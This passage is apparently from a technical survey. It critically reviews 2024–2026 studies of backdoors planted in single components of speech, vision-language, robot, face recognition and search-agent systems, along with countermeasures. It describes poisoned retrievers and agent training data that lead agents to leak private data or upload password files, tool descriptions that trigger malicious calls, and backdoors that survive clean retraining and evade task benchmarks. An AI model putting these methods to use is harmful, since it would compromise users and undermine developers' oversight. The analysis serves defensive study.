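Some defences search the training data for poisoned examples. They collect all the examples with one label, such as "angry", and examine the feature vectors that the network computes for them. The genuine examples contain anger and the poisoned ones contain the trigger, so their vectors should form separate groups. A standard version of this method, activation clustering, divides the vectors into two clusters and checks whether either looks poisoned.

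When Fortier and colleagues tried this on the speech system, the two clusters separated men from women. The system had learned several tasks at once, and gender affected the vectors more than the click did. With four clusters, the method isolated the poisoned recordings, but a defender would not know to choose four.

A defender could try several numbers of clusters and listen to samples from each. Since the click is as loud as the speech, this might well work here. It would be much less useful against a trigger that people cannot hear, because the defender would have to decide which of many clusters was suspicious, and the data for a system trained on many tasks can cluster in many harmless ways. The method also needs access to the poisoned training data.

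The test also provides weak evidence about off-target change. If poisoned recordings still group by gender, the encoder has not erased the speaker's gender from them, but the language model may report it incorrectly.

### Connectors in vision-language models

The speech study used one small architecture, one type of trigger, and an ordinary poisoning method not designed to hide the backdoor or make it last. Other attacks on speech systems don't need an added sound. In *You Are the Trigger* (2026), the trigger is a particular person's natural voice, and as little as two minutes of recordings of that person was enough to plant the backdoor.

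Work on images suggests that connectors can carry backdoors better than the speech results imply. *ProjLens* (2026) trained only the connector of the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5 on partly poisoned data. It planted four backdoors, which made the model refuse to answer, add a fixed phrase, describe the wrong picture, or comply with harmful requests.

The table compares the results with those of the original model, which scored 80.2% on POPE, an object-recognition test, and 24.3% on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about pictures. The last column shows how likely the model was to produce the attacker's output on clean inputs before and after poisoning, measured as a normalised probability rather than a share of answers.

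| Backdoor | Attack success | POPE | MathVista | Probability of the attacker's output on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 91.8% | 80.9% | 21.9% | 13.3% → 50.9% |
| Fixed phrase | 98.3% | 79.2% | 23.9% | 0.6% → 4.7% |
| Wrong picture | 97.0% | 82.2% | 23.9% | 4.6% → 9.1% |
| Harmful compliance | 82.0% | 62.5% | 17.7% | 17.4% → 72.4% |

The researchers' claim that the model kept its general abilities is roughly true of the first three backdoors, but the fourth lowered its POPE score by 17.7 points. They also cite a rise in accuracy on clean questions from 57.9% to 66.7% with the refusal backdoor, but the original model had not been trained on those questions.

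The refusal backdoor made the model assign a much higher probability to refusing clean questions, but it still almost never refused them, so ordinary scores did not show the change. *ProjLens* attributes this to the connector, which stores the backdoor by moving the vectors of all images towards the attacker's output, and those of triggered images further. To measure the shift, a tester would need to know which output to look for and have access to the model's probabilities.

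The refusal backdoor also failed with smaller triggers. A small coloured patch succeeded only 1.5% of the time and a small area of noise 7.7%, compared with 91.8% for noise over the whole image. A poisoned component can respond only to what the clean components upstream pass on to it, and a classifier trained to spot the small patch in the connector's output found only 11% of the triggered images.

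Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by tailoring the trigger to each input. Their attacker trains a connector on 450 clean samples, one poisoned sample and 49 altered copies of it, so that vectors in one small region produce the answer "This is a backdoor". To attack the finished system, the attacker slightly adjusts an image or sound until its vector falls in that region. The encoder and language model stay clean and frozen.

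In three systems, the attack worked at least 99.5% of the time on the kind of input used for poisoning, and it often worked on other kinds too. With a connector poisoned only through images, 99.2% of adjusted sounds produced the attacker's answer in one system, though only 61% did in another. No clean input produced that answer, and caption quality hardly changed, but Wang and colleagues checked this only on the kind of input used for poisoning. Captions of sounds also scored less than 0.01 out of 1 on one common measure before poisoning, so they could hardly have got worse.

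The backdoor also contributed less to this attack than one might assume from the success rates. When the researchers left the connector clean and searched directly for input changes that produced the same answer, they succeeded with 81.5% of images and 98.5% of sounds. The poisoned connector raised these rates to 99.5% and 99.2% in the corresponding test, a gain of 18 percentage points for images and less than one for sounds. The researchers argue that the direct search needs feedback from the deployed system, while their attack does not. But their attacker already has copies of all three components and could probably run the direct search on those.

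A similar search can activate a backdoor that an attacker planted using only text. In *Under the Skin*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) started with vision-language models that responded to a trigger word, then altered images until the images' vectors had the same effect as the word.

### Robots that users train further

The reused component stayed frozen in the speech experiments, but robot users often train a downloaded model further, which may overwrite a backdoor. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (*Inject Once Survive Later*, 2026) studied vision-language-action models, which take camera images and instructions and output movements. They first trained a clean model on several tasks to see which parts changed. The vision encoder, the connector and the language model changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce movements and read the robot's joint positions.

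They then planted a backdoor in the stable parts only, keeping the others frozen, and trained the whole model on clean data as a user would. The trigger was an everyday object, such as a blue mug. They calculated attack success as

$$\Big(1-\frac{a^*}{c^*}\Big)\cdot\frac{a}{c},$$

where $a$ and $c$ are the shares of tasks that the attacked and clean robots complete without the trigger, and $a^*$ and $c^*$ are the shares with it. In one set of simulated tasks, the attacked robot completed 95.6% without the mug and 2.0% with it. The clean robot completed 96.9% and 96.2%, which gives an attack success of 96.6%. The robot doesn't have to perform any particular harmful action, because the measure counts any failure that the trigger causes.

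Averaged over four sets of tasks, the attack success rate after the user's training was 95.3% when the backdoor was in the stable parts and 10.8% when it was in the parts that change most. When the attacker had poisoned the whole model, the rate was 42.2%, probably because some of the backdoor was in parts that the user's training overwrote. So an attacker can do better by changing less of the model, although the stable parts here include nearly all of it.

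Without the trigger, robots with the backdoor in the stable parts performed almost as well as clean ones, completing 95.0% of the simulated tasks compared with 96.4%. Zhou and colleagues also tested a real robot arm on three tasks, where the attack success rate was 79.8%. The clean arm completed 29.3% of these tasks, and the attacked arm completed 28.3% without the trigger and about 5% with it. An operator used to seeing the arm fail most of the time might not connect the extra failures with the blue mug that triggers them.

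## Measurements of a complete face recognition pipeline

Unlike the speech and robot systems, face recognition systems often have a component meant to reject suspicious inputs, called the liveness check. In a paper accepted for the 2026 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning, Le Roux and colleagues measured how often a backdoor in one component gets an attacker past all the others.

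### The pipeline and the attack

Suppose an office uses face recognition to open its front door. The camera image goes through five stages:

1. The detector draws a box around each face and marks five landmarks, namely the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth.
2. Alignment rotates, rescales and crops the face so that the eyes are always in the same place. This step is ordinary geometry, not a neural network.
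3. The liveness check classifies the aligned face as live or as a spoof, such as a printed photo or a video on a screen.
4. The feature extractor turns the face into a vector of 512 numbers.
5. The matcher compares this vector with those of enrolled employees, and opens the door if the cosine similarity with one of them is high enough.

The attacker plants a backdoor in one of the three networks by poisoning its training data or supplying the finished model. An insider, such as a dishonest employee, then enrols while wearing the trigger, so the stored vector reflects the trigger more than the face. Anyone who later wears the same trigger can match the insider's record and enter.

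The study also tested extractor backdoors that need no insider and are meant to make a triggered face match many honest users. These attacks succeeded at most 15.2% of the time, and the highest rates came from extractors that had learned ordinary face recognition poorly.

The researchers combined two detectors, two liveness checks and five extractors into 20 systems. The study covers 15 attack scenarios, which differ in the component they target, the trigger and the method. The triggers include a small patch of random noise, a pair of glasses, and faint stripes across the whole face. For most tests, the researchers added the trigger digitally to photos from a set showing 256 people. The set has 4,096 photos, half of live faces and half of spoofs.

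### Each component alone

The table compares clean detectors and liveness checks with backdoored ones. Average precision summarises how many faces a detector finds and how many of its detections are really faces. The equal error rate is the liveness check's error rate at the setting where it rejects live faces as often as it accepts spoofs.

| Component | Measure | Clean | Backdoored | Attack success alone |
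|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector (MobileNetV1) | Average precision | 97.8% | 97.9–98.7% | 76.6–99.3% |
| Detector (ResNet50) | Average precision | 99.0% | 98.5–98.7% | 87.7–99.6% |
| Liveness check (AENet) | Equal error rate | 2.8% | 2.0–3.4% | 99.9–100% |
| Liveness check (MobileNetV2) | Equal error rate | 4.5% | 3.4–5.5% | 100% |

The second row leaves out one detector that failed to learn its backdoor.

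The study plots how often each extractor rejects genuine matches against how often it accepts false ones. Most backdoored extractors have curves close to those of the clean ones. At a setting that allows one false match in 1,000, a noise-patch backdoor raised MobileFaceNet's false rejection rate from 7.3% to 8.5% and lowered GhostFaceNet's from 16.7% to 14.5%. But at one false match in 10,000, MobileFaceNet's rate rose from 15.3% to 20.1%, which a high-security site might notice. The backdoored extractors had also trained for longer than the clean ones, which may hide some of the damage. Two other backdoored extractors failed to learn ordinary recognition and would have been easy to spot.

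Results for another attack on liveness checks are less favourable to the attacker. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki, 2025) tests an attack that hides the features of one spoof inside photos of live faces, so that a check trained on them will accept that spoof. The attack reached 100% success in two settings, but only at poisoning rates of 50% and 60%, compared with 10% in the study of the full pipeline. The average error rate fell from 2.56% to 1.98% in one of these settings but rose from 12.68% to 19.06% in the other, a rise that is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of "almost no change".

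### The Survival Rate

Le Roux and colleagues calculate the Survival Rate from three rates, all for triggered images:

$$\text{SR}=\text{AP}_{\text{detector}}\times\text{FAR}_{\text{liveness}}\times\text{FAR}_{\text{extractor}}.$$

AP is the detector's average precision. The liveness check's false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of detected faces it accepts. The extractor's FAR is the share of face pairs from different people that it matches, counting only faces that passed both earlier stages.

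In the most successful attack on one of the systems, the detector had a backdoor that responds to stripes, and every other component was clean. The detector's average precision on striped faces was 97.4%, the liveness check accepted 97.6% of them, and the extractor matched 98.3% of the remaining pairs. The Survival Rate is therefore

$$0.974\times0.976\times0.983\approx0.934.$$

On clean photos, the same system looked normal. The detector's average precision was 99.4%, compared with 99.2% for a clean detector. The liveness check accepted 96.0% of live faces in both systems, and the extractor rejected 3.5% of genuine matches instead of 3.7%. (The study labels the 96.0% a false rejection rate. But Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Face Detection*, a companion paper, give a false rejection rate of 4.0% for the same clean check, so the column almost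 certainly contains acceptance rates.)

The Survival Rate formula covers only the attacker's visit, but the insider also has to pass the detector and the liveness check when enrolling. If a trigger gets past both checks 20% of the time and then always matches, the Survival Rate is 20%. If the insider has only one attempt and the two visits are independent, both visits succeed only 4% of the time. An insider who can keep trying will eventually succeed, although repeated failures might attract attention.

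### How a tilted face fooled clean components

The striped-face attack is a landmark-shift backdoor. To plant it, the researchers added the trigger to faces in the detector's training photos and rotated the correct landmarks by 30 degrees. The trained detector still finds faces that carry the trigger but reports rotated landmarks for them. The alignment step then rotates the image to correct the false tilt, which leaves an upright face crooked.

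The liveness check and the extractor were trained on properly aligned faces, so their behaviour on crooked ones is unpredictable. Here, both made errors that helped the attacker. The liveness check accepted nearly all the crooked faces, and the extractor apparently gave them vectors too similar to tell people apart. The crookedness itself seems to matter, because MobileFaceNet wrongly matched 83% of pairs when a small patch, instead of stripes, triggered the landmark shift, but only 2.9% of properly aligned pairs with a noise patch.

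A different liveness check can stop the attack. The landmark-shift attack using stripes had a Survival Rate of 82% to 94% with AENet, whichever detector and extractor the researchers used. With MobileNetV2, the rate was 0.7% to 1.6%, because this check rejected almost all the crooked faces. An attacker who doesn't know which liveness check the office uses can't predict which result to expect.

Success on the detector alone was also a poor predictor of success in the full system. With fainter stripes, one altered detector passed the test for shifted landmarks on 87.3% of triggered faces when tested alone, but in the full system its landmarks hardly moved and the Survival Rate was 7.8%.

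### Triggers that other stages filtered out

Le Roux and colleagues found that the extractor may not be the best target for a backdoor, even though it determines who someone is. With a noise-patch backdoor in the extractor, 97.8% of the pairs that reached it matched, but the clean liveness check accepted only 20.5% of the patched faces, so the Survival Rate was 19.8%. The people in these photos were live, so the rejections were errors, but they protected the system. The check probably rejected these faces because a pasted noise patch resembles the visual flaws it learned to associate with spoofs. Stripes changed the photo more evenly, and the check accepted 79.4% of striped faces.

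When the backdoor is in the liveness check, the trigger must still survive alignment. In these tests, the researchers used spoofs instead of live faces. The table gives the results for AENet.

| Trigger | Triggered spoofs accepted, check alone | Triggered spoofs accepted, full system | Clean spoofs accepted, full system | Pairs matched by the clean extractor | Survival Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
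| Stripes | 100% | 97.7% | 14.4% | 89.6% | 82.5% |
| Glasses | 100% | 86.6% | 21.0% | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| Noise patch | 99.9% | 43.3% | 18.8% | 2.9% | 1.2% |
| Optimised patch | 100% | 7.0% | 7.9% | 3.3% | 0.2% |

An attacker designs an optimised patch pixel by pixel to strongly activate chosen neurons in the network. In the full system, the patch worked no better than no trigger at all. Alignment probably ruins the pattern, because rotating and rescaling a photo mixes neighbouring pixels. Stripes and glasses have simple, large shapes that look much the same after alignment.

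These backdoored checks accepted 8% to 21% of clean spoofs in the full system, although their equal error rates were at most 3.4% when they were tested alone. The study doesn't report how many of the same spoofs a clean check would accept. The backdoor may have made the check noticeably worse at rejecting spoofs, or the photos may have been harder to classify.

The Survival Rate also understates the danger of a backdoored liveness check, because it only counts matches between different people. An attacker could instead hold up a printed photo of an honest employee with the trigger added. This requires no insider, and the extractor only has to recognise the employee. If the noise patch doesn't interfere with this, the chance of success is about $0.993\times0.433\times0.967$, or 42%, rather than 1.2%.

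Le Roux and colleagues also added a network that rejects faces of poor image quality before the liveness check. With the noise-patch backdoor in the extractor, the Survival Rate was 51.3%, more than twice the rate without the extra network. Adding a filter cannot let more images through, so the two experiments must have differed in some other way, and their results don't show whether quality checks help.

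### The same patterns in clean systems

The researchers conclude that "a single backdoor is enough to hijack" a face recognition system. Testing this claim requires knowing how often the same triggers succeed when no component has a backdoor. The study doesn't report this for stripes, but its figures allow an estimate. A clean detector had an average precision of 94.2% on striped faces, a clean AENet accepted 79.4% of them, and a clean MobileFaceNet matched 89.6% of striped pairs in the table of spoofs above. Multiplying the three gives about 67%. The estimate is rough because the MobileFaceNet figure comes from spoofs and the others from live faces.

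The next table repeats the calculation for all five extractors, in systems with the MobileNetV1 detector and AENet.

| Extractor | No backdoor (estimate) | Backdoor in the extractor | Landmark-shift backdoor in the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GhostFaceNet | 50% | 71.9% | 82.9% |
| IRSE50 | 16% | 35.9% | 92.3% |
| MobileFaceNet | 67% | 71.3% | 93.4% |
| ResNet50 | 48% | 71.5% | 93.0% |
| RobFaceNet | 71% | 71.6% | 93.9% |

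A backdoor in the extractor adds almost nothing for MobileFaceNet and RobFaceNet, because the stripes already make the clean extractor mistake one person for another. The detector backdoor adds at least 20 points in every system, but only with this liveness check.

The noise patch depends much more on the backdoor. With the patch, about 3% of pairs matched in a clean MobileFaceNet and 97.8% in a backdoored one. But an attacker can also produce false matches without tampering with any component. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a mask-like pattern that covers the few facial features extractors rely on most. If an insider enrols while wearing it, others who wear it can then match the insider. Across tests on six extractors, five commercial services and three devices, the highest success rate was 100%.

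When Le Roux and colleagues added a pattern of this kind to photos in an entirely clean system, 23.6% of attempts survived, slightly more than the 19.8% for the noise-patch backdoor. The backdoor's advantage is that its trigger can be smaller and less conspicuous.

Another detector backdoor better supports the claim that one backdoor is enough. In a face-generation attack, the detector learns to report a square containing the trigger as a face, complete with landmarks. The insider enrols the square, and the attacker later presents the same pattern. With clearly visible stripes, this attack had a Survival Rate of 68% to 84% in all 20 systems. The extractor behaves normally, since two crops of the same pattern do look alike. A clean detector would presumably ignore the square, although the study doesn't report a test of this. Anyone who looked at the enrolment photo would see that the stored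 "face" was a square of stripes.

### Printed triggers and a sticky note

The researchers also printed the detector triggers on white paper and held them in front of a webcam. Face generation worked reliably, with a Survival Rate above 95% when the insider and the attacker used the same pattern. The landmark-shift attack, which had the best digital results, was less practical because the landmarks flickered between their correct and rotated positions. The researchers could not calculate a Survival Rate for it.

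In another test, the trigger was a beige sticky note held in the hand. The researchers photographed a note 20 times from different angles, used the photos to plant a backdoor in MobileFaceNet, and collected images of ten people over two days. About 70% of attempts survived when both images came from the same day, but about 20% did when they came from different days, probably because the lighting changed. The lower figure is more relevant to a real attack, since the insider would normally enrol well before anyone else used the trigger. The trigger also failed when a hand covered two or more of the note's edges, or when someone crossed it out with a pen.

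### Countermeasures

For detectors, Le Roux and colleagues recommend in the companion paper that developers run a second, independently trained detector and compare the results. The system-level study contains evidence that this would work against landmark shifts. It measured the shifts by comparison with a separate detector, and the average distance between the two detectors' landmarks rose from 14.7 on clean faces to 125.7 on striped ones.

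The companion paper also suggests simple rules, such as requiring the eyes to be above the nose and the mouth below it. Such a rule would catch a backdoor that swaps an eye with a corner of the mouth, which the researchers also built, but it would probably miss a 30-degree rotation. If the nose is at $(0,0)$ and the eyes are at $(\pm1,1)$, rotating the face by 30 degrees about the nose puts the eyes at heights of 0.37 and 1.37, both still above the nose.

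For liveness checks, Le Roux and colleagues recommend existing defences for image classifiers. For extractors, they advise training on many people and limiting the number of photos of each, because an extractor still learned the noise-patch backdoor when 0.05% of its training images carried the patch, but not when 0.01% did. With batches of 1,024 images, that is one poisoned image in every two batches and one in every ten, respectively. The researchers suspect that the extractor forgets the trigger if it appears too rarely.

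They also tested their own defence, called Early Identity Pruning. The poisoned photos teach the extractor to assign anyone with the trigger to one chosen identity. Because a patch is easier to learn than a face, the extractor learns this identity unusually fast. Every 500 batches, the defence removes the identity that the extractor recognises best from the training data, until it has removed ten. In all five extractors, attack success fell to zero within 3,000 batches, and accuracy on clean faces was similar to that of a normally trained model. The defence also removed nine honest identities out of thousands.

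The defence only helps developers who train the extractor themselves, because someone who downloads a finished one has no training data to prune. An attacker who knew about the defence might choose a trigger that takes longer to learn, or spread the poison over more than ten identities. The experiments did not cover either strategy.

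## Measurements of search systems and tool-using agents

A face recognition system runs its stages once in a fixed order, but a search agent works in a loop, using the results of one search to choose the next. If a user asks where a film's director was born, the agent searches for the film, reads who directed it, searches for that person, and answers once it decides it has enough information.

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-R*, describe a typical design. If $Q$ is the user's question, $A$ the agent, $R$ the retriever and $h_{t-1}$ everything the agent has written and read so far, then round $t$ consists of

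$$q_t=A(Q,h_{t-1}),\qquad D_t=R(Q,q_t),\qquad h_t=h_{t-1}\cup\{q_t,D_t\},$$

where $q_t$ is the new query and $D_t$ the passages that come back. After each round the agent decides whether to search again. The retriever receives $Q$ along with every query, to help it find passages that serve the whole question. But this also means that a trigger in the question reaches the retriever in every round, whatever the agent writes.

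### Faults that fade and faults that persist

More rounds of searching can either reduce or increase the errors that a faulty component causes, depending on how the agent uses the results. Suppose the component spoils each search with a probability of 50%, independently, and the agent searches three times. The fault causes an error 12.5% of the time if one good search is enough for a correct answer, but 87.5% of the time if one spoiled search is enough to mislead the agent.

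In *KidnapRAG*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested search agents against PoisonedRAG, a planted-text attack designed for systems that search only once. Across 12 combinations of agent, language model and dataset, the agents gave the attacker's answer 0% to 10% of the time, but their share of correct answers fell by 7 to 24 percentage points. They often rejected the attacker's answer without finding the right one. The attacker's answer was a harmful response, which may have been easier to reject than a plausible wrong answer.

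In *ADMIT* (2025), planted passages misled a fact-checking agent 88% to 94% of the time. The agent wrote its own queries, but they still retrieved nearly all the planted passages.

*SEAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how the attack's success faded from round to round. The researchers gave an agent a malicious tool whose description contained an instruction to call it whenever a certain garbled string appeared. They placed the string in a different round of a 20-round task each time and ran every version 20 times. For most models, success dropped to nearly zero in later rounds, and one small model never called the tool. When the researchers began that model's reasoning with a few words about corrupted text, it called the tool about 90% of the time or more in every round. The instruction had been in the model's context throughout, but had not appeared in its reasoning.

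### A malicious retriever

An altered retriever can act on every search, so it doesn't depend on the agent's attention. *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) studied an attacker who supplies only the retriever. The attacker did not alter the agent, which was based on a small Qwen model, or its Wikipedia passages.

Earlier attacks on retrieval required adding documents to the collection. The backdoored retriever in *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers* (2024) works normally on clean queries but returns the attacker's passages on triggered ones, so the attacker must also get those passages into the victim's collection. In *Phantom*, Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024) planted a single document without modifying the retriever. They wrote the document so that the retriever would find it only when a query contained a chosen name. Neither attack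 works on a collection that outsiders can't add to, such as a company's official manuals.

Xu and colleagues altered two published retrievers, E5 and Contriever, by training them on 27,500 normal examples and about 2,750 that contained a trigger. They built three kinds of backdoor:

- The first hides evidence by ranking barely relevant passages above useful ones. In one example, the agent needed a single search to name J. G. Ballard as the author of *Empire of the Sun*. With the trigger, it searched five times and gave no answer.
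- The second returns the same existing document again and again. The researchers chose the article on Pavia Cathedral, which then appeared among the top three results of every search for at least 99.8% of triggered questions. The agent sometimes took its answer from the article. Asked about the US president's helicopter, it replied "Leonardo da Vinci", whom the article mentions.
- The third prolongs the search by favouring passages of a kind that, in recorded searches, had not led the agent to stop.

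The tests used 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, and TriviaQA. The F1 score measures how well the words of an answer match those of the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Backdoor | Change in F1 on clean questions | Fall in F1 caused by the trigger | Average searches, clean | Average searches, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden evidence | −1.5 to +1.9 | 18.8 to 30.9 | – | – |
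| Repeated document | −2.4 to −0.3 | 22.5 to 30.1 | 1.6 to 2.2 | 2.5 to 3.1 |
| Prolonged search (strongest version) | −2.6 to −1.0 | 24.0 to 28.9 | 1.5 to 2.2 | 2.9 to 4.0 |

The three backdoors have more similar effects than their aims suggest. The second lengthened searches by nearly one round, although it was trained only to change the ranking of one document, apparently because an agent that reads poor evidence keeps searching. The third lowered F1 about as much as the other two, so it makes the victim's answers less accurate as well as slower. Its strongest version also increased the text in the agent's context by 81% to 87%.

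Monitoring the number of searches per question works poorly if the trigger is rare. If 1% of HotpotQA questions contained the trigger for the strongest version, the average would rise only from about 2.23 to 2.24 searches. Looking for individual questions that take many searches is no easier, since one clean question took 27.

### How large is the clean gap?

For the hidden-evidence backdoor, Xu and colleagues report that F1 on clean questions rose by at most 1.92 points and fell by at most 1.52. They give no error bars. If the two scores being compared came from separate sets of 1,000 questions, their difference would have a standard error of about 2.2 points and a 95% margin of error of about 4.3.

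Both retrievers were tested on the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise. If exactly one of the two leads to a correct answer on 10% of questions, the margin of error is about 2 points, and a measured loss of 1.5 points could reflect anything from a gain of 0.4 to a loss of 3.5. So even the largest measured loss could be due to chance, but the test could also have missed a real loss of 3 points. The trigger's effect is far too large to be due to chance.

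The twelve comparisons are more reassuring together than individually, because scores rose in six and fell in six, with an average gain of 0.1 points. For the other two backdoors, clean F1 fell in all ten comparisons, including those with weaker versions of the third backdoor, by an average of 1.4 points. This suggests a small real loss, although several comparisons share the same baseline, and one baseline score that was high by chance would make all of them look like losses. Baseline scores did vary considerably. The original E5 retriever scored 55.5 on HotpotQA in one experiment and 59.4 in another, a larger difference than the change in clean score in any of the comparisons.

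The search logs would provide a better clue. Retrievers with the repeated-document backdoor returned the article on Pavia Cathedral for 1.8% to 2.7% of clean questions, while the original retrievers never returned it.

### An ordinary word as the trigger

One of the triggers was the word "author". To test whether ordinary use could activate the backdoor, Xu and colleagues took from each dataset 90 questions that already contained the word and left them unchanged. F1 was 13.9 to 34.7 points lower with the backdoored retrievers than with the original ones. The main experiment did not test the original retrievers on questions with an inserted trigger, so it could not rule out that the awkwardness of an extra word lowered F1. This comparison shows that, at least for "author", the backdoor causes the drop.

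A test set may contain the trigger without revealing the backdoor. The trigger word "author" appears in about 0.8% of TriviaQA questions, or eight in a test of 1,000. The altered E5 retriever scored about 16 points lower on these questions, which would lower the average for the whole test by only 0.13 points.

The agent writes its own queries, so it can also introduce the trigger word. This may explain some of the cases where the cathedral article appeared for a clean question. An attacker who uses such a trigger doesn't need access to anyone's questions, but can't control whom the backdoor affects.

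### What "persistence" means in BackdoorAgent

Feng and colleagues use "persistence" for a different quantity. They tested seven published attacks, which enter through an agent's planning, memory, or tools and surroundings, on agents that answer questions, write code, use websites and make driving decisions. With GPT models, they report persistence rates of 43.58% for planning attacks, 77.97% for memory attacks and 60.28% for tool attacks.

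Their results list the same three numbers as average attack success rates. These numbers exactly match the averages for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini on three of the four tasks. The fourth task is web use, where attacks on GPT-4o-mini nearly always failed. Including it lowers the averages to about 37%, 68% and 52%.

The figures give the share of triggered runs that ended as the attacker wanted. They don't show how many steps the trigger's influence lasted, which components passed it on, or how often it stopped partway through a run. They also omit how often an agent did the same harmful thing without a trigger.

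The ranking of the three stages depends on which attacks the researchers chose. The planning figure for GPT models comes from a single attack. The tool figure is the average of two attacks, which succeeded about 88% and about 33% of the time.

Feng and colleagues also conclude that attacks with high success rates often leave task accuracy largely intact. That is plausible for coding, where an agent can write a correct program and also delete a database. In one such test, the attack succeeded 98.0% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini completed 56.7% of the tasks, compared with 59.0% without an attack.

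The question-answering results are hard to interpret. The attacker's goal is a wrong answer, but in one test GPT-5-mini gave the attacker's answer 93.5% of the time and a correct answer 57.4% of the time, supposedly in the same runs. If so, at least half of its answers must have been counted as both correct and wrong.

In *Stateful Agent Backdoors*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured persistence more directly. Their backdoored models receive the trigger once, store their progress in the agent's memory, and continue the attack in later sessions. The researchers measured the share of runs still following the attacker's plan after each session. For Llama-3.1-8B, the shares over five sessions were 100%, 100%, 84.7%, 84.7% and 82.7%, so most of the failures happened in the third. When they ran the models without the trigger, 0% to 7.3% of runs included some step of the attack, depending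 on the model, but at most 0.7% attempted the final step.

### Three ways to compromise an agent's training

Developers often train agents on recordings of other agents at work. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) examines three points at which an attacker can interfere with this process. The attacker can supply some of the recordings, release a backdoored model for developers to train further, or plant instructions in a web page or tool that a "teacher" agent uses while making the recordings. In the third case, the teacher obeys the instructions, and the new agent learns from its example.

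The harmful action was sending a user's private data to an outside server. The researchers tested the attack on τ-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, and WebArena, a set of tasks on websites. On τ-Bench, 40 poisoned recordings among about 4,000 had no effect, 80 produced an attack success rate of 1%, and 100 produced 97%. Planting instructions for the teacher produced success rates of 100% on τ-Bench and 92% on WebArena.

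Boisvert and colleagues report that agents trained on poisoned recordings completed as many tasks as agents trained on clean ones, but their test can rule out only a large difference. On τ-Bench, a 7-billion-parameter model with 5% poisoned data completed 35.4% of tasks, with a standard error of 2.6 points, so the difference between two such models has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points. For the attack through the teacher, they compare the poisoned agent's 43.8% with the 22.6% that the model achieved before any training. This comparison shows that training improved the agent, but it doesn't show whether the poison reduced the improvement.

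Even a perfectly measured task score would reveal little about this backdoor. In one example, the agent looks up a customer's details, sends them to the attacker, and then changes the order as the customer asked. The benchmark checks whether the agent completed the task, so the run can count as a success. When a WebArena agent was trained to go to the attacker's website instead, the attack succeeded 69% of the time, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks. Task scores expose a backdoor only if the test contains the trigger and the harmful action interferes with the task.

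Training that rewards only completed tasks can also leave a backdoor in place. Boisvert and colleagues trained a poisoned agent with reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks, rewarding each success. After three passes, task completion rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while attack success barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%.

### Whether clean training removes the backdoor

Boisvert and colleagues also trained backdoored models further on thousands of clean examples. Attack success stayed above 90% on τ-Bench and at 100% on WebArena. The WebArena result is more striking because the clean examples came from the same collection that the attacker had poisoned. For τ-Bench, only 70 of the 1,000 to 5,000 clean examples involved airline bookings, the test's domain, and the rest were general examples of tool use.

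*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result for agents that fix software. The trigger was a code comment, and the harmful action was to upload a file of passwords and keys. The table gives the attack success rate on 100 triggered inputs.

| Model | As released | After training on clean recordings | After further reinforcement learning |
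|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion parameters | 100% | 7% | 8% |

The two studies used different tasks, triggers and training methods, so they don't show why one backdoor survived and the other mostly disappeared. Attackers can also prepare a backdoor for later clean training. Zhan and colleagues strengthened the backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model and made it more compatible with clean training before releasing the model. Attack success was 74% after training on the clean recordings and 76% after reinforcement learning.

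After reinforcement learning, none of these models took the backdoor action on any of 100 clean inputs, but the largest one was not stealthy on a standard software benchmark. The original model solved 33.7% of the problems, and the backdoored version solved 6.7%. A developer who ran the benchmark before using the model would have noticed the drop. The two smaller original models solved none of the problems, so the benchmark could not show a drop for them.

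The retriever backdoor was as durable as the one in the WebArena agents. Xu and colleagues trained an altered retriever on clean examples for up to 30 passes. In the best result for HotpotQA, F1 was 55.5 on clean questions but only 25.5 on triggered ones.

### Altered weights and altered context

The attacks that alter retrievers or train agents on poisoned recordings change a model's weights. The planted documents that Choi and colleagues tested and the tool description of Zhou, Li and colleagues change only the text that enters an agent's context. The attacks on GPT models in BackdoorAgent also did not change the language model's weights, since researchers outside OpenAI cannot edit them.

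Evidence about planted documents does not automatically apply to backdoored retrievers, or vice versa. Deleting a planted document ends that attack but does not fix a retriever whose weights respond to the word "author". Further training may weaken a backdoor in the weights, but it does not remove a planted document. The fading that Choi and colleagues observed depends on the agent finding better passages in later searches, which an altered retriever can prevent. Planted text in the context also leaves a record that a developer can read, whereas an altered retriever's log shows only genuine documents in a strange order.

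One experiment by Boisvert and colleagues links the two kinds. In the attack through the teacher, the trigger was the planted instruction itself, so they could test the same text on the new agent before and after training. The rate at which the agent obeyed it rose from 17% to 100% on τ-Bench and from 41% to 92% on WebArena. Part of the increase may reflect greater competence, since the WebArena agent completed only 0.6% of its tasks before training and may also have lacked the skill to carry out the attacker's instructions. An agent trained on clean recordings would have been a better comparison.

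## Experiments with parts that act only after they are combined

In most of the experiments so far, a tester who had the trigger could have shown it to the compromised component alone and seen something odd, such as an unusual feature vector. A dormant component, by contrast, shows no harmful behaviour until someone combines it with other parts, even if its trigger or payload is present.

Such a component can be harmless alone and still have features that reveal its danger to someone who examines it alone. Researchers can support the claim that it is harmless alone by running it and counting harmful outputs. The claim that nobody can discover its danger by examining it alone is much stronger. It needs a proof or a determined search that fails, and most of the studies below offer at best a few detectors that found nothing.

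### A token that is rare in one model and frequent in another

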